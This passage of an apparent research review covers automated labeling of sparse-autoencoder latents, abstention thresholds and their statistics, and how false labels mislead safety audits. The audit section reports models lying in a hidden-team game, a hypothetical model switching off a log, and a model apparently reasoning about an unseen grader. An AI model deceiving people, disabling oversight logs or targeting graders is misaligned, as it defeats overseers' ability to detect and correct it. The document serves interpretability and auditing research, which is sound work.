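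### Disagreement between readers

Kim and colleagues report agreement between pairs of experts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each had assigned categories at random in their usual proportions. If two experts agree on 70 percent of latents and chance would give 40 percent, kappa is 0.5. The study's values were 0.48 to 0.66, conventionally described as moderate to substantial agreement. More than one expert labeled only 33 latents by hand, and the published totals imply that each pair of experts had only 16 to 25 in common. If the kappas come from those latents, a few different verdicts would have changed them substantially.

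The order in which the experts read the evidence also mattered. One expert looked at the explainers' shared phrases before the excerpts. For one latent, this expert found few matches for the shared phrase "missing" and rejected the labels, but later noticed that the excerpts expressed the same idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more latents. The other two experts formed their own idea from the excerpts first and made no such reversals.

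Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed random sets of sentences in with the top sentences for neurons, which makes it possible to measure recall on random material. Recall on the 29 random sets was 48 percent if the verdict requires both annotators to find no pattern, and 86 percent if one is enough. Of the 25 neurons, 12 percent would have counted as meaningless under the stricter rule and 20 percent under the looser one. Nobody knows whether those neurons had a pattern, so precision again can't be calculated.

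The annotators disagreed on 38 percent of the random sets but only 8 percent of the neurons. Disagreement between two annotators is therefore weak evidence that there is no coherent concept to find, and a reason to get a third opinion before publishing a label.

### Patterns that a second attempt finds

Many "no pattern" verdicts may be premature. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* uses agents that form a hypothesis about a latent, write new text to test it, measure the activations and revise. On latents that are hard to interpret, the agents' labels predicted activations with 7.7 percent greater accuracy than existing methods. One latent that had seemed opaque to the researchers turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. They argue that latents once thought uninterpretable may need more than a single attempt. The average gain doesn't show how many latents this is true of, because it could come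 from a slight improvement on every latent or a large one on a quarter of them while the rest stayed opaque.

*SAGE* reports larger gains. Its agent uses GPT-5 for every role. It reads the ten excerpts that activate a latent most strongly, proposes several explanations and writes test text for each. The agent accepts an explanation if the text activates the latent strongly, rejects it if repeated tests fail, revises it after a partial match, and tries a different test after a flat contradiction. The standard method had labeled one latent as negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE's agent found that "won't" and "don't" did not activate the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't".

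The SAGE paper compares its method with Neuronpedia's single-attempt method, also run with GPT-5, on 120 latents from three models. Averaged over the 12 layers tested, the share of newly written sentences that activated the latent rose from 0.30 to 0.59 with SAGE, while the correlation between predicted and real activations rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. A large gain on the first measure is expected, because it closely resembles the test SAGE uses to improve its labels.

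A hasty reader might dismiss some of the latents. One responds to "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", which have no meaning in common but all have an "m" with "st" close behind it. This latent is not noise, but its exact rule is still unclear. SAGE described it as two separate word detectors and noted that "Amsterdam" and "hamster", which also fit the pattern, don't activate it.

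DECODE's records also suggest that some verdicts were hasty. In the last step, experts took a closer look at 147 latents whose labels had failed an earlier step, and labeled them. The published counts imply that they moved 66 of these, or 45 percent, back to "well explained". Most of the earlier failures probably came from a cutoff or a classifier, not from an expert's rejection.

Other studies found no advantage for agents. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent tools for testing hypotheses and steering the model. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, and its labels for 27 latents averaged 81.6 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for EleutherAI's single-attempt pipeline. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had an agent describe the roles of attention heads and other components in six known circuits. The agent made about 14 tool calls per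 component and did about as well as the same model given a fixed set of results in one pass.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked human experts to label the 27 latents, and the experts' labels averaged only 67.6 percent. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the SAE limits how high labels can score, since some latents may have no pattern that fits in a sentence. Their examples support at least as well the explanation that the scorer handles qualified labels badly. A human label covering "so far", "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 percent on detection, while "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 percent. Another human label scored below chance even though it held up in manual tests. More than 98 percent of a latent's activations fall outside the strongest group and look much noisier, and a label needs qualifications to account for them. A low score for a careful label is therefore poor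 evidence that a component has no pattern.

Repeated testing helps make labels more exact. It has also found patterns in some latents that had looked meaningless, but no study reports what share of "no pattern" verdicts it overturns.

### Whether more attempts mean more false labels

An agent that keeps trying will eventually find a label that passes. Persistence is useful if the component has a pattern and harmful if it is a null component, which is one known to have no pattern because of how it was built or chosen. No published study seems to have tested a labeling agent on null components.

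The risk of labeling a component that has no clear meaning depends on how the agent selects its final label. Suppose a worthless label passes the test 2 percent of the time, as with 20 test excerpts and a pass mark of 15. An agent that tries five unrelated labels and keeps any that passes would label such a component about 10 percent of the time, rising to 60 percent with 45 attempts. Real attempts on one component resemble each other, which lowers these rates, but agents do make repeated attempts. In one run, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent made 45 attempts at rewording a label to gain 2 percentage points, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and the standard pipeline.

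Choosing the best of several labels can also make an agent look better than it is. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compared an original label with up to four revisions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of latents, depending on the model that wrote the labels. But if there were four revisions and all five labels were equally good, a revision would still rank first 80 percent of the time. The win rate alone is therefore little evidence that revising helped, although some labels clearly improved, such as one that changed from describing expressions of knowledge about technology to "informal French".

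Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that when the original label still ranked highest, the latent was typically poorly defined or had several meanings. Their agent flags such latents instead of forcing a single label on them. It does this when several different hypotheses have comparable support. On a null component, all hypotheses would have about equally weak support, so the agent might well report several meanings where there are none.

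SAGE's opening prompt requires hypotheses whatever the excerpts look like, but a random label is unlikely to pass its test, because a rarely active latent won't respond to text written from that label. The method has a different weakness, which is that it can accept an explanation that is too narrow. If a latent is active on 500 unrelated words, one of them "terrestrial", then text containing "terrestrial" would activate it every time, and the agent could accept "the word 'terrestrial'" as the label. Only a test on the latent's other excerpts would reveal the mistake.

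The simplest safeguard is to keep some excerpts away from the agent and test its final label on them once. In the example above, this would bring the rate of false labels back to 2 percent or less, however many attempts the agent had made. The agent also needs a limit on attempts and a way to end with "no pattern found".

### Building a test with known answers

Measuring precision and recall properly requires components for which the right verdict is known. There are several ways to get them.

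**Shuffled examples.** The easiest null is the control suggested for intruder detection, a set of excerpts that each come from a different latent and keep their original marks. The excerpts should also keep their activation strengths, or the explainer could recognize the controls by their format. Some sets will have something in common by accident, which may explain some of the patterns that annotators saw in Bolukbasi and colleagues' random sets, since each set came from a single collection of text.

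**Latents from noise.** Heap and colleagues print 19 latents from their control, which used random noise for embeddings. The explainer had no option to decline and labeled every one, usually with a list of parts of speech. One label was that no part of speech stands out as a pattern. But the 16 latents printed with scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.57 on fuzzing, while 16 random latents from the normal model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, so a threshold of 0.6 would have separated the two groups.

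This result is far better than the 10 percent recall of DECODE's thresholds, probably because these nulls are too easy. A latent computed from noise has almost no connection with the text, whereas a poor latent in a normal SAE may follow a partial pattern, so its label can still score fairly well. Some of the noise latents may not be nulls. For three of the 16, all five printed excerpts start at the beginning of a text, which suggests that the latent responds to position. A model can still detect position when its input is noise. Anyone using such latents as controls should first check whether they respond to position.

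The same kind of control can also test the scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs for image models with an untrained SAE and with random activations. One common interpretability score barely differed among the three, so a pipeline that relied on it could not have detected a component with no coherent concept.

Random directions are not ideal for testing "no pattern" verdicts, because annotators saw patterns in most of those from BERT, so "no pattern" is not known to be the right answer. They can still serve as a baseline for coherence. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own behavior, draws them fairly by sampling from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real activations and rescaling the result, so that the control follows the directions in which activations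 vary.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) includes 60 artificial components that each respond to two unrelated concepts, such as winter sports and botany. The right verdict for these is "several unrelated patterns". A proposed extension would combine excerpts from 1, 2, 5 or 20 well-understood latents, so that the right answer ranges from a single label for one latent to "no shared pattern" for 20. The intermediate mixtures would show at what point an explainer reports no shared pattern, and whether it does so too early. Mixtures in which half of the excerpts share a topic could imitate the partial patterns of real latents.

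**Planted functions.** The two-concept components belong to a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions with known rules, which an explainer has to work out by trying inputs. In one group, a language model rates how closely a word is related to a hidden concept. The ratings averaged 0.85 for words that people had chosen for the concept and 0.08 for words from other concepts. The best agent of 2023 failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. Because every function follows a rule, any "no pattern" verdict would be wrong, and the benchmark could measure how often an explainer gives one. It can't measure recall because it has no functions without a rule. Some functions do give random output over part of their range, and the explainer has to report which part. Adding functions that give each word a fixed random rating would fill the gap.

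For activation explainers, a planted secret word serves the same purpose, although every model that Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp tested had a secret. As a check, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often each secret word appears in descriptions of models that have a different secret. These false mentions were rare for most words. But on Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions where it was wrong, so its appearance in descriptions of the model whose secret was "book" was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

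| Test item | Correct verdict | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated excerpts | No shared pattern | Human readers gave verdicts (Bolukbasi and colleagues); apparently untried on explainers that may decline |
| Latents from noise | No shared pattern, if position is ruled out | An explainer labeled them without the option to decline (Heap and colleagues) |
| Random directions | Not known | Human readers compared them with neurons (Bolukbasi and colleagues) |
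| Two unrelated concepts | Several unrelated patterns | Explainers had to describe them (Schwettmann and colleagues) |
| Many unrelated latents | No shared pattern | Proposal only |
| Planted functions | The known rule | Explainers had to describe them (Schwettmann and colleagues) |
| Random fixed ratings | No shared pattern | Proposal only |

A useful test could be small. With 100 null components, a measured recall of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If an explainer dismisses none of 300 coherent components, its rate of wrong dismissals is probably below 1 percent. The share of patternless components in a real SAE would still be unknown, so the pipeline should report precision for several plausible shares.

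## Setting the threshold for abstaining

A pipeline that publishes labels will publish some false ones, even if its explainer often abstains and its confidence is well calibrated. How readily the explainer should abstain depends on how much harm a false label does compared with a missing one. Selective prediction, the theory of classifiers that can abstain, shows how to use that comparison to set a confidence threshold for abstaining.

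### Chow's rule

Suppose a false label costs $F$, an abstention costs $A$ and a correct label costs nothing. If a proposed label has probability $p$ of being right, publishing it costs $(1-p)F$ on average, while abstaining costs $A$. Publishing is at least as good as abstaining when $(1-p)F \le A$, which rearranges to

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{A}{F}.$$

Chow's rule sets the threshold by how much worse a false label is than an abstention. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the rule to a 1970 paper. If a false label is ten times as bad as an abstention, a label needs a 90 percent chance of being right. If it is twice as bad, 50 percent is enough. The rule uses only this ratio, so nobody has to measure how bad either outcome is on its own.

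The scoring rule that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed for tests gives the same result when its threshold $t$ is $1 - A/F$.

The penalties can differ between components. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a penalty for abstaining that varies from case to case. An auditor might set a higher $A$ for latents that strongly affect the model's output, because leaving those unexplained does the most harm to an audit.

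The rule also assumes that $p$ is a true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A labeling pipeline could use separate thresholds for rare and dense latents, but it would have to check a sample of each kind.

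Scores for free text are especially hard to read as probabilities. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that may decline to caption a picture. A separate model scored each caption's similarity to its picture. Correct captions typically scored higher for some concepts than for others, so a single cutoff was too strict for some pictures and too lenient for others. Part of their solution was to compare the caption's score with the scores of similar but wrong captions for the same picture. A pipeline could do the same with detection scores by comparing each label's score with those of a few similar but wrong labels.

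### Coverage and selective risk

A pipeline can also set a threshold without probabilities if people have checked some of its labels. It ranks the checked components by confidence and counts the false labels from the top down. Coverage is the share of components that get a label, and selective risk is the share of those labels that are false:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_{\text{labeled}}}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{n_{\text{false}}}{n_{\text{labeled}}}.$$

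Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold.

In an invented example, people check the proposed labels of 1,000 latents drawn at random from a larger SAE. The 400 labels with the highest confidence include 20 false ones, the top 600 include 60, and all 1,000 include 300. Each abstention carries a penalty of 1.

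| Latents labeled | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost if $F = 10$ | Total cost if $F = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | undefined | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Top 400 | 40% | 5% | 800 | 640 |
| Top 600 | 60% | 10% | 1,000 | 520 |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 30% | 3,000 | 600 |

With $F = 10$, for instance, labeling the top 400 gives a penalty of 200 for the 20 false labels and 600 for the abstentions. This total is the lowest of the four options, so the pipeline should stop at 400. With $F = 2$, it should stop at 600.

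Chow's rule gives the same answers when applied to the marginal labels. The 200 latents ranked between 400 and 600 have 40 false labels, or 20 percent. That is above the 10 percent the rule allows when $F = 10$, but well below the 50 percent it allows when $F = 2$. Of the last 400 labels, 60 percent are false, which is too many in either case.

The limit applies to each label, but it is easy to apply it to the average by mistake. With $F = 10$, the top 600 meet the limit on average because exactly 10 percent of their labels are false. Publishing them gives a total loss of 1,000, the same as publishing nothing, because the worse labels further down the ranking add exactly as much loss as the good ones at the top remove.

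Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that meaningful costs are often hard to state, for example in deciding when an autopilot should hand over to a human driver. Instead of setting costs, one can set a maximum selective risk and label as many components as it allows, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold.

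A target risk still implies a judgment about how much worse a false label is than an abstention, whether or not anyone has thought about it. In the invented example, a target of 10 percent leads to labeling the top 600, which is the best option only if a false label is between 1.7 and 5 times as bad as an abstention.

The area under the risk-coverage curve measures how well the confidence ranks the labels, and lower is better. In the example it is about 0.115, if the curve is flat up to 40 percent coverage and straight between the later points. A random ranking would give 0.30, and a perfect one, with all 300 false labels at the bottom, would give about 0.05. Franc and colleagues describe the area as the average selective risk when someone picks the coverage at random, so it gives weight to coverages that nobody would choose. For a safety audit, it is more useful to compare two sources of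 confidence by their risk at the coverage the audit needs.

### An upper bound on the error rate

The 5 percent selective risk in the example comes from one sample of labels, and the rate in the whole SAE could be higher. If $k$ of $m$ accepted labels are false, an upper bound $b$ on the true rate is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer false labels if the true rate is $b$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound falls below the true rate for at most 5 percent of samples. The bound is 7.2 percent for 20 false labels among 400, and 12.2 percent for 60 among 600. A team that wants to promise at most 10 percent false labels could therefore publish the top 400 but not the top 600.

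These figures apply only if the team chose the threshold before looking at the checked labels. A team that tries ten thresholds and keeps the one with the highest coverage has ten chances to benefit from a count that is low by chance. If the ten counts were independent, at least one of the bounds could fail in 40 percent of samples. The real figure is lower because the sets of labels overlap. Researchers who test thousands of components face the same problem, which is why they need to control the false discovery rate.

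The simplest correction is to fix ten thresholds in advance and use $\delta/10$ for each, so that the chance that any of the ten bounds fails stays below $\delta$. This raises the bounds in the example to 8.5 percent for the top 400 and 13.6 percent for the top 600. The team could also use half of the checked labels to choose the threshold and the other half to calculate the bound, which needs no correction but leaves fewer labels for each step.

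Geifman and El-Yaniv automated this procedure. Their algorithm sorts the checked cases by confidence and tries the middle case's confidence as the threshold. If the upper bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. With 1,000 cases this takes ten steps, and each step uses $\delta/10$.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with a network that was wrong on about 6.5 percent of them. They set thresholds on about 5,000 pictures and tested them on another 5,000, with $\delta = 0.001$. For a target of 1 percent, the network answered 78.6 percent of the test pictures and got 0.92 percent of its answers wrong. The error also stayed below the bound for all five other targets they reported. However, the proof treats each threshold as fixed, while the search picks later thresholds based on earlier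 error counts. Fixing the thresholds in advance avoids this problem.

Showing that few accepted labels are false requires checking many of them. Even if none turn out to be false, a team needs to check about 300 to claim with 95 percent confidence that the false-label rate is below 1 percent, or about 530 if it tries ten thresholds. The bound also assumes that the checkers' judgments are correct. If they miss one false label in five, 20 reported false labels correspond to about 25 real ones.

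### Conformal risk control

A different method, conformal risk control, limits the average loss on the next case. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use a loss between 0 and 1 and write $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ for its average over $n$ checked cases at threshold $\lambda$. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

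The added $1/(n+1)$ allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. The expected loss on that case is then at most $\alpha$, however the data are distributed.

The guarantee requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss, but raising it can increase selective risk. For example, if 5 percent of the 400 most confident labels are false, and two of those false labels are in the top ten, raising the threshold until only the top ten remain increases selective risk from 5 to 20 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can fail by an arbitrary amount when the requirement isn't met.

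It does work for the share of all components that get a false label, because a stricter threshold can only lower that share. For the top 600 in the example, the left side of the formula is 61/1,001, or 6.1 percent. But this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a pipeline that labels only 5 percent of components would meet it even if every label were false.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a version for selective risk. It picks the lowest threshold at which the observed risk is at most $\alpha$. The probability that an accepted answer is wrong is then at most

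$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places in the ranking by which the threshold can move when one case is left out. If $\alpha$ is 10 percent, $n$ is 1,000 and $K$ averages 5, the correction is about 0.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos expects $K$ to be small when the confidence ranks cases reasonably well, and suggests estimating it by resampling the data.

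The conformal guarantee is an average over all the samples the team might have checked, so one unlucky sample could still lead to a much higher error rate. The binomial bound limits how often that happens. This makes it more useful to a team auditing one SAE, because the team usually has only one checked sample.

### Moving a threshold to another layer, SAE or text source

These guarantees hold only if the checked components are a fair sample of the ones that the pipeline will label. Conformal methods require exchangeability, which means that swapping a checked case with a new one would not change the probabilities. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any model involved in the loss must stay fixed. For a labeling pipeline, that includes the explainer, the scorer and their prompts. A random sample of latents from one SAE represents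 the rest of that SAE, but not another layer, another SAE or the same latents on different text.

In the invented example, the threshold for the top 400 accepts 380 of the 700 correct labels and 20 of the 300 false ones, so the selective risk is 5 percent. Suppose that in another layer only 300 of 1,000 proposed labels are correct, and that the threshold accepts the same proportions of correct and false labels. It would then accept about 163 correct labels and 47 false ones, and the selective risk would rise to 22 percent. This increase would come from the larger share of false labels among those proposed, since the confidence measure would separate correct labels from false ones equally well in both layers.

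In practice the scores change too. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, labeled and scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

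A value of 1 means that each latent gets the same score every time. For detection on Pythia-160M, the value was 0.75 when the explainer changed but only 0.15 when the text source changed. The average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text sources. A cutoff could therefore pass a similar number of latents on each source but pass different ones.

Some of this is legitimate, since a latent for program code should score differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was poor even between two collections of general web text. Reliability can also be low if the latents differ little in quality, because there is then little lasting variation to detect.

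Reliability was just as low, at 0.18, when van der Ben and colleagues only drew new random excerpts from the same source. A guarantee remains valid despite this noise, provided the pipeline scores the checked latents and the new ones in the same way, because both sets of scores then contain the same noise. But the noise makes the ranking worse, which lowers coverage at any given risk. Averaging scores over several draws should help.

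A threshold can also keep its error rate when the model gets less information. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 300 multiple-choice questions about videos and state its confidence. With up to 18 frames per video, a confidence threshold reduced the error rate from 23.6 percent to 9.4 percent and left 63.7 percent of the questions answered. With only 6 frames, the model's median confidence was still 0.9, which Ortiz takes as evidence that the model doesn't recognize when it lacks information. Yet the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9 percent, while the share of questions answered fell to 53.7 percent. That error rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, since only about 160 answers were accepted, and it could be measured only by checking the new answers.

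A pipeline that moves to a new layer should do the same. If it keeps the old threshold and people check 100 randomly chosen labels that pass, there is no need to correct for choosing the threshold. If two of the 100 are false, the upper bound on the share of false labels among those that pass is 6.2 percent.

### Cutoffs in current pipelines

Researchers now mostly set cutoffs by convention, convenience or statistical significance, not by comparing the harm of a false label with that of an abstention. Some cutoffs only ensure that there is enough evidence. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), a study of SAEs for medical text, considers only latents with at least 250 activating examples in 49 million tokens. *ScopeSAE* (2026) counts latents as interpretable if they pass filters on activation and number of contexts, then has GPT-4o score 100 of them. As with selective risk, readers can't judge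 an average score for latents that passed a filter without knowing the coverage, which is the share that passed.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) keeps only latents whose labels have an F1 score above 0.9, but it tests each label on just five activating and five inactive texts. A label passes if the scorer makes no mistakes, or a single mistake on an inactive text. With so few texts, this cutoff rejects many good labels by chance. A label that lets the scorer judge each text correctly 90 percent of the time would fail the test 46 percent of the time. Five inactive texts are also too few to expose very broad labels, and some of these passed, including "Human-related Processes" and "Natural Phenomena and Processes".

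*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, has a better-justified cutoff. A latent counts as interpretable if the solver finds the intruder at least half the time, while guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. Each latent had at least 24 trials, so a latent with no pattern would pass at most once in a thousand attempts. A looser criterion, with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, accepts 61 of 141 latents, but about seven would pass even if none had a pattern. Both criteria limit how often a patternless latent passes, but the harm from publishing explanations depends on how many of the passing latents are patternless.

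Other cutoffs are chosen for the study's convenience. For example, the default score of 0.35 in DECODE, the tool by Kim and colleagues, was chosen to give a near-even split. When DECODE's users leave a latent undecided, they can apply a "safe default" that sends it on for further diagnosis instead of accepting its label. This option reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse, but doesn't quantify the difference. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) typically drops latents that an automated pipeline rates below 3 out of 5 for "Interestingness". This filter increased the share of latents with statistically significant results, but an interesting label can still be false.

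Any flaw in the test also affects a cutoff on its score, such as the marks that let Chen outscore language models without reading the labels. Hand-checking avoids this problem and can also show how bad a false label must be, compared with an abstention, for an existing cutoff to be right. A team would check a random sample of the labels just above the cutoff. If one in five is false, the cutoff is right if a false label is five times as bad as an abstention. If a false label is worse than that, the cutoff should be higher.

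### Three outcomes

Chow's rule allows only one kind of refusal, but a pipeline may also report that a component has no shared pattern. That report can be wrong, so it needs its own loss. Let $p$ be the probability that the proposed label is right and $q$ the probability that the component has no shared pattern. The two can add up to less than 1, because the component may have a different pattern from the one the label describes. Let $N$ be the loss from wrongly reporting no shared pattern, and $A$ the loss from leaving the component undetermined.

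| Entry | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Label | $(1-p)F$ |
| No shared pattern | $(1-q)N$ |
| Undetermined | $A$ |

The pipeline should choose the entry with the lowest expected loss. With $F = 10$, $N = 4$ and $A = 1$, it publishes a label if $p$ is at least 0.9 and gives the verdict "no shared pattern" if $q$ is at least 0.75. Otherwise it records the component as undetermined, with "too little data" or "no pattern found" as the reason. Suppose a latent has $p = 0.15$ and $q = 0.6$. The expected loss is 8.5 for publishing the label, 1.6 for the verdict and 1 for undetermined, so the latent stays undetermined. If further tests raise $q$ to 0.85, the expected loss of the verdict falls to 0.6, and the pipeline gives that verdict.

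The value of $q$ also depends on the SAE. In the earlier calculation, the same pipeline had a $q$ of 0.84 on an SAE with many patternless components and 0.30 on one with few. With the costs above, the pipeline should publish "no shared pattern" verdicts for the first SAE and record "no pattern found" for the second.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a similar system for checking scientific claims. It can answer that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and it withholds any answer whose confidence is too low. It treats a claim as refuted only if a sentence contradicts one of the claim's critical conditions, not merely because support is missing. Labeling pipelines likewise should not treat a failed label as proof that a component has no shared pattern.

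Abdaljalil and colleagues assume that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting it, and that abstaining carries no penalty. Under Chow's rule, a system with no penalty for abstaining would answer only when certain, so they need a separate limit on how far coverage may fall. Abstaining on a component does carry a penalty, because someone has to return to the component later or do without a label for it. If nobody will return to it, $A$ should include the value of the label that a better explainer might have found.

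### What to publish with the labels

People who use a set of labels need enough information to judge whether the threshold suits their purpose. The table shows what a team could publish for the invented example if it had fixed ten thresholds in advance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Costs | A false label costs 10 times as much as an abstention |
| Coverage | 40 percent |
| Estimated selective risk | 5 percent, and at most 8.5 percent with 95 percent confidence |
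| Basis for the estimate | 1,000 hand-checked latents, drawn at random from this SAE |
| Reasons for the 600 abstentions in the sample | 350 labels below the threshold, 150 cases of too little data, 80 of no pattern found and 20 of no shared pattern |
| Where the estimate applies | This model, layer, SAE, text source, explainer and scorer |

Each component's entry should also give the reason for abstaining, so that someone who finds no label can see whether more text or a better explainer might help. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting details that let others repeat the scoring, including the size and domain of the text source, how the pipeline selected the excerpts, the number of random draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability.

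Each label's score should also have a margin of error. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) estimates the detection score on text the explainer has not seen and gives it a confidence interval. If a scorer is right on 16 of 20 excerpts, the score is 0.80, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.58 to 0.92.

The team can also publish the risk-coverage curve and put the withheld labels, with their confidence, in a separate file. Someone who only wants to browse the SAE, and who considers a false label twice as bad as a missing one, could then use the top 600 labels. Keeping the file separate makes search tools less likely to display the doubtful labels as if they had passed.

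## What confident false labels cost in a safety audit

False labels probably do the most harm in a safety audit, in which people examine a model for hidden or unintended behavior, often before its release. Auditors mainly search labels for dangers such as deception, read the labels of components that are active in a suspicious transcript, or use an activation explainer to look for information that the model's output doesn't reveal. In each case, a false label can raise a false alarm, falsely reassure the auditors or misdirect the investigation.

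### Searching for a danger by name

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested automatic labels for SAE latents of Llama 3.1 8B. One latent had a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it was also active on "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. An auditor who searched for "hazards" and counted this latent's activations would wrongly count the camera sentence as a reference to danger.

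A false label can also hide a component from a search. One latent was labeled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee. It was active on "cup of poison" and "drank poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone. A search of the labels for "poison" would miss it. Ronge and colleagues also found labels that fit their latents well. They picked their examples instead of drawing a random sample, so we can't tell from these cases how common such errors are.

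Even when a search finds a component with the right name, the component may be inactive when it matters. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gave 38 models a made-up record of a party game in which the model secretly leads one team and the other players demand to know which side it is on. Lying gives the model the best chance of winning, and all 38 lied at least once.

The researchers then looked at latents with automatic labels about deception in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs. The latents labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one latent, labeled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. An auditor who relied on the other two would have concluded that the model was being honest.

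In a second test, on Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 latents with labels related to deception, and the model kept lying. Using the same method to turn down a latent labeled for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them. The researchers call these results preliminary. They ran as few as two games with some models and do not report how often each latent was active.

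The deception labels may even be true and still mislead an auditor. A latent that is active on stories about betrayal can be correctly labeled "deception and betrayal" even if it is inactive when the model itself lies. The auditor then mistakes a description of text for a description of the model's conduct. To avoid this, the auditor should check that the latent is active during known lies before counting its inactivity as evidence of honesty.

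### Reading the labels in a transcript

An auditor who already has a suspicious transcript can list the latents active on each token and read their labels. Dense latents, which are active on most tokens, can mislead the auditor if their labels are wrong. Ronge and colleagues found one labeled "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings" that is active on 93.9 percent of tokens, and one labeled for climate change that is active on 96.7 percent. If a model had switched off a log, the "oversight" label would appear beside nearly every token of the transcript and look like a discovery. The label would also appear throughout unrelated text, such as a recipe, so running the same list on a few ordinary transcripts would expose the mistake.

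Labels also influence what a reader sees. One of the experts who worked with Kim and colleagues could not find a concept in a latent's excerpts, so the expert tried a label the explainers had proposed, "careful examination of records". The expert rejected it after rereading the excerpts and finding several mismatches. An auditor reading hundreds of labels beside one transcript has less time to check each label, and a suspicious transcript makes a sinister label easier to believe.

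### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and they are now common in such audits, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Researchers later used them in the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. The output could mislead auditors, since most of the claims from the versions for open models had no support in the text. The auditors therefore treated it as a source of hypotheses. They read it for themes, gave more weight to details that recurred across tokens, checked claims about the input against the transcript, and looked for confirmation from other methods.

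Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the verbalizer's explanations mentioned Russian at points well before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted the languages named in the explanations for five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language. The language of the coming answer appeared early and persistently, while other foreign languages hardly appeared at all. If the verbalizer had been naming languages without basis, the wrong ones should have appeared too.

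An explanation led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. They later found training data that matched this description, which confirmed the fault without relying on the explanation.

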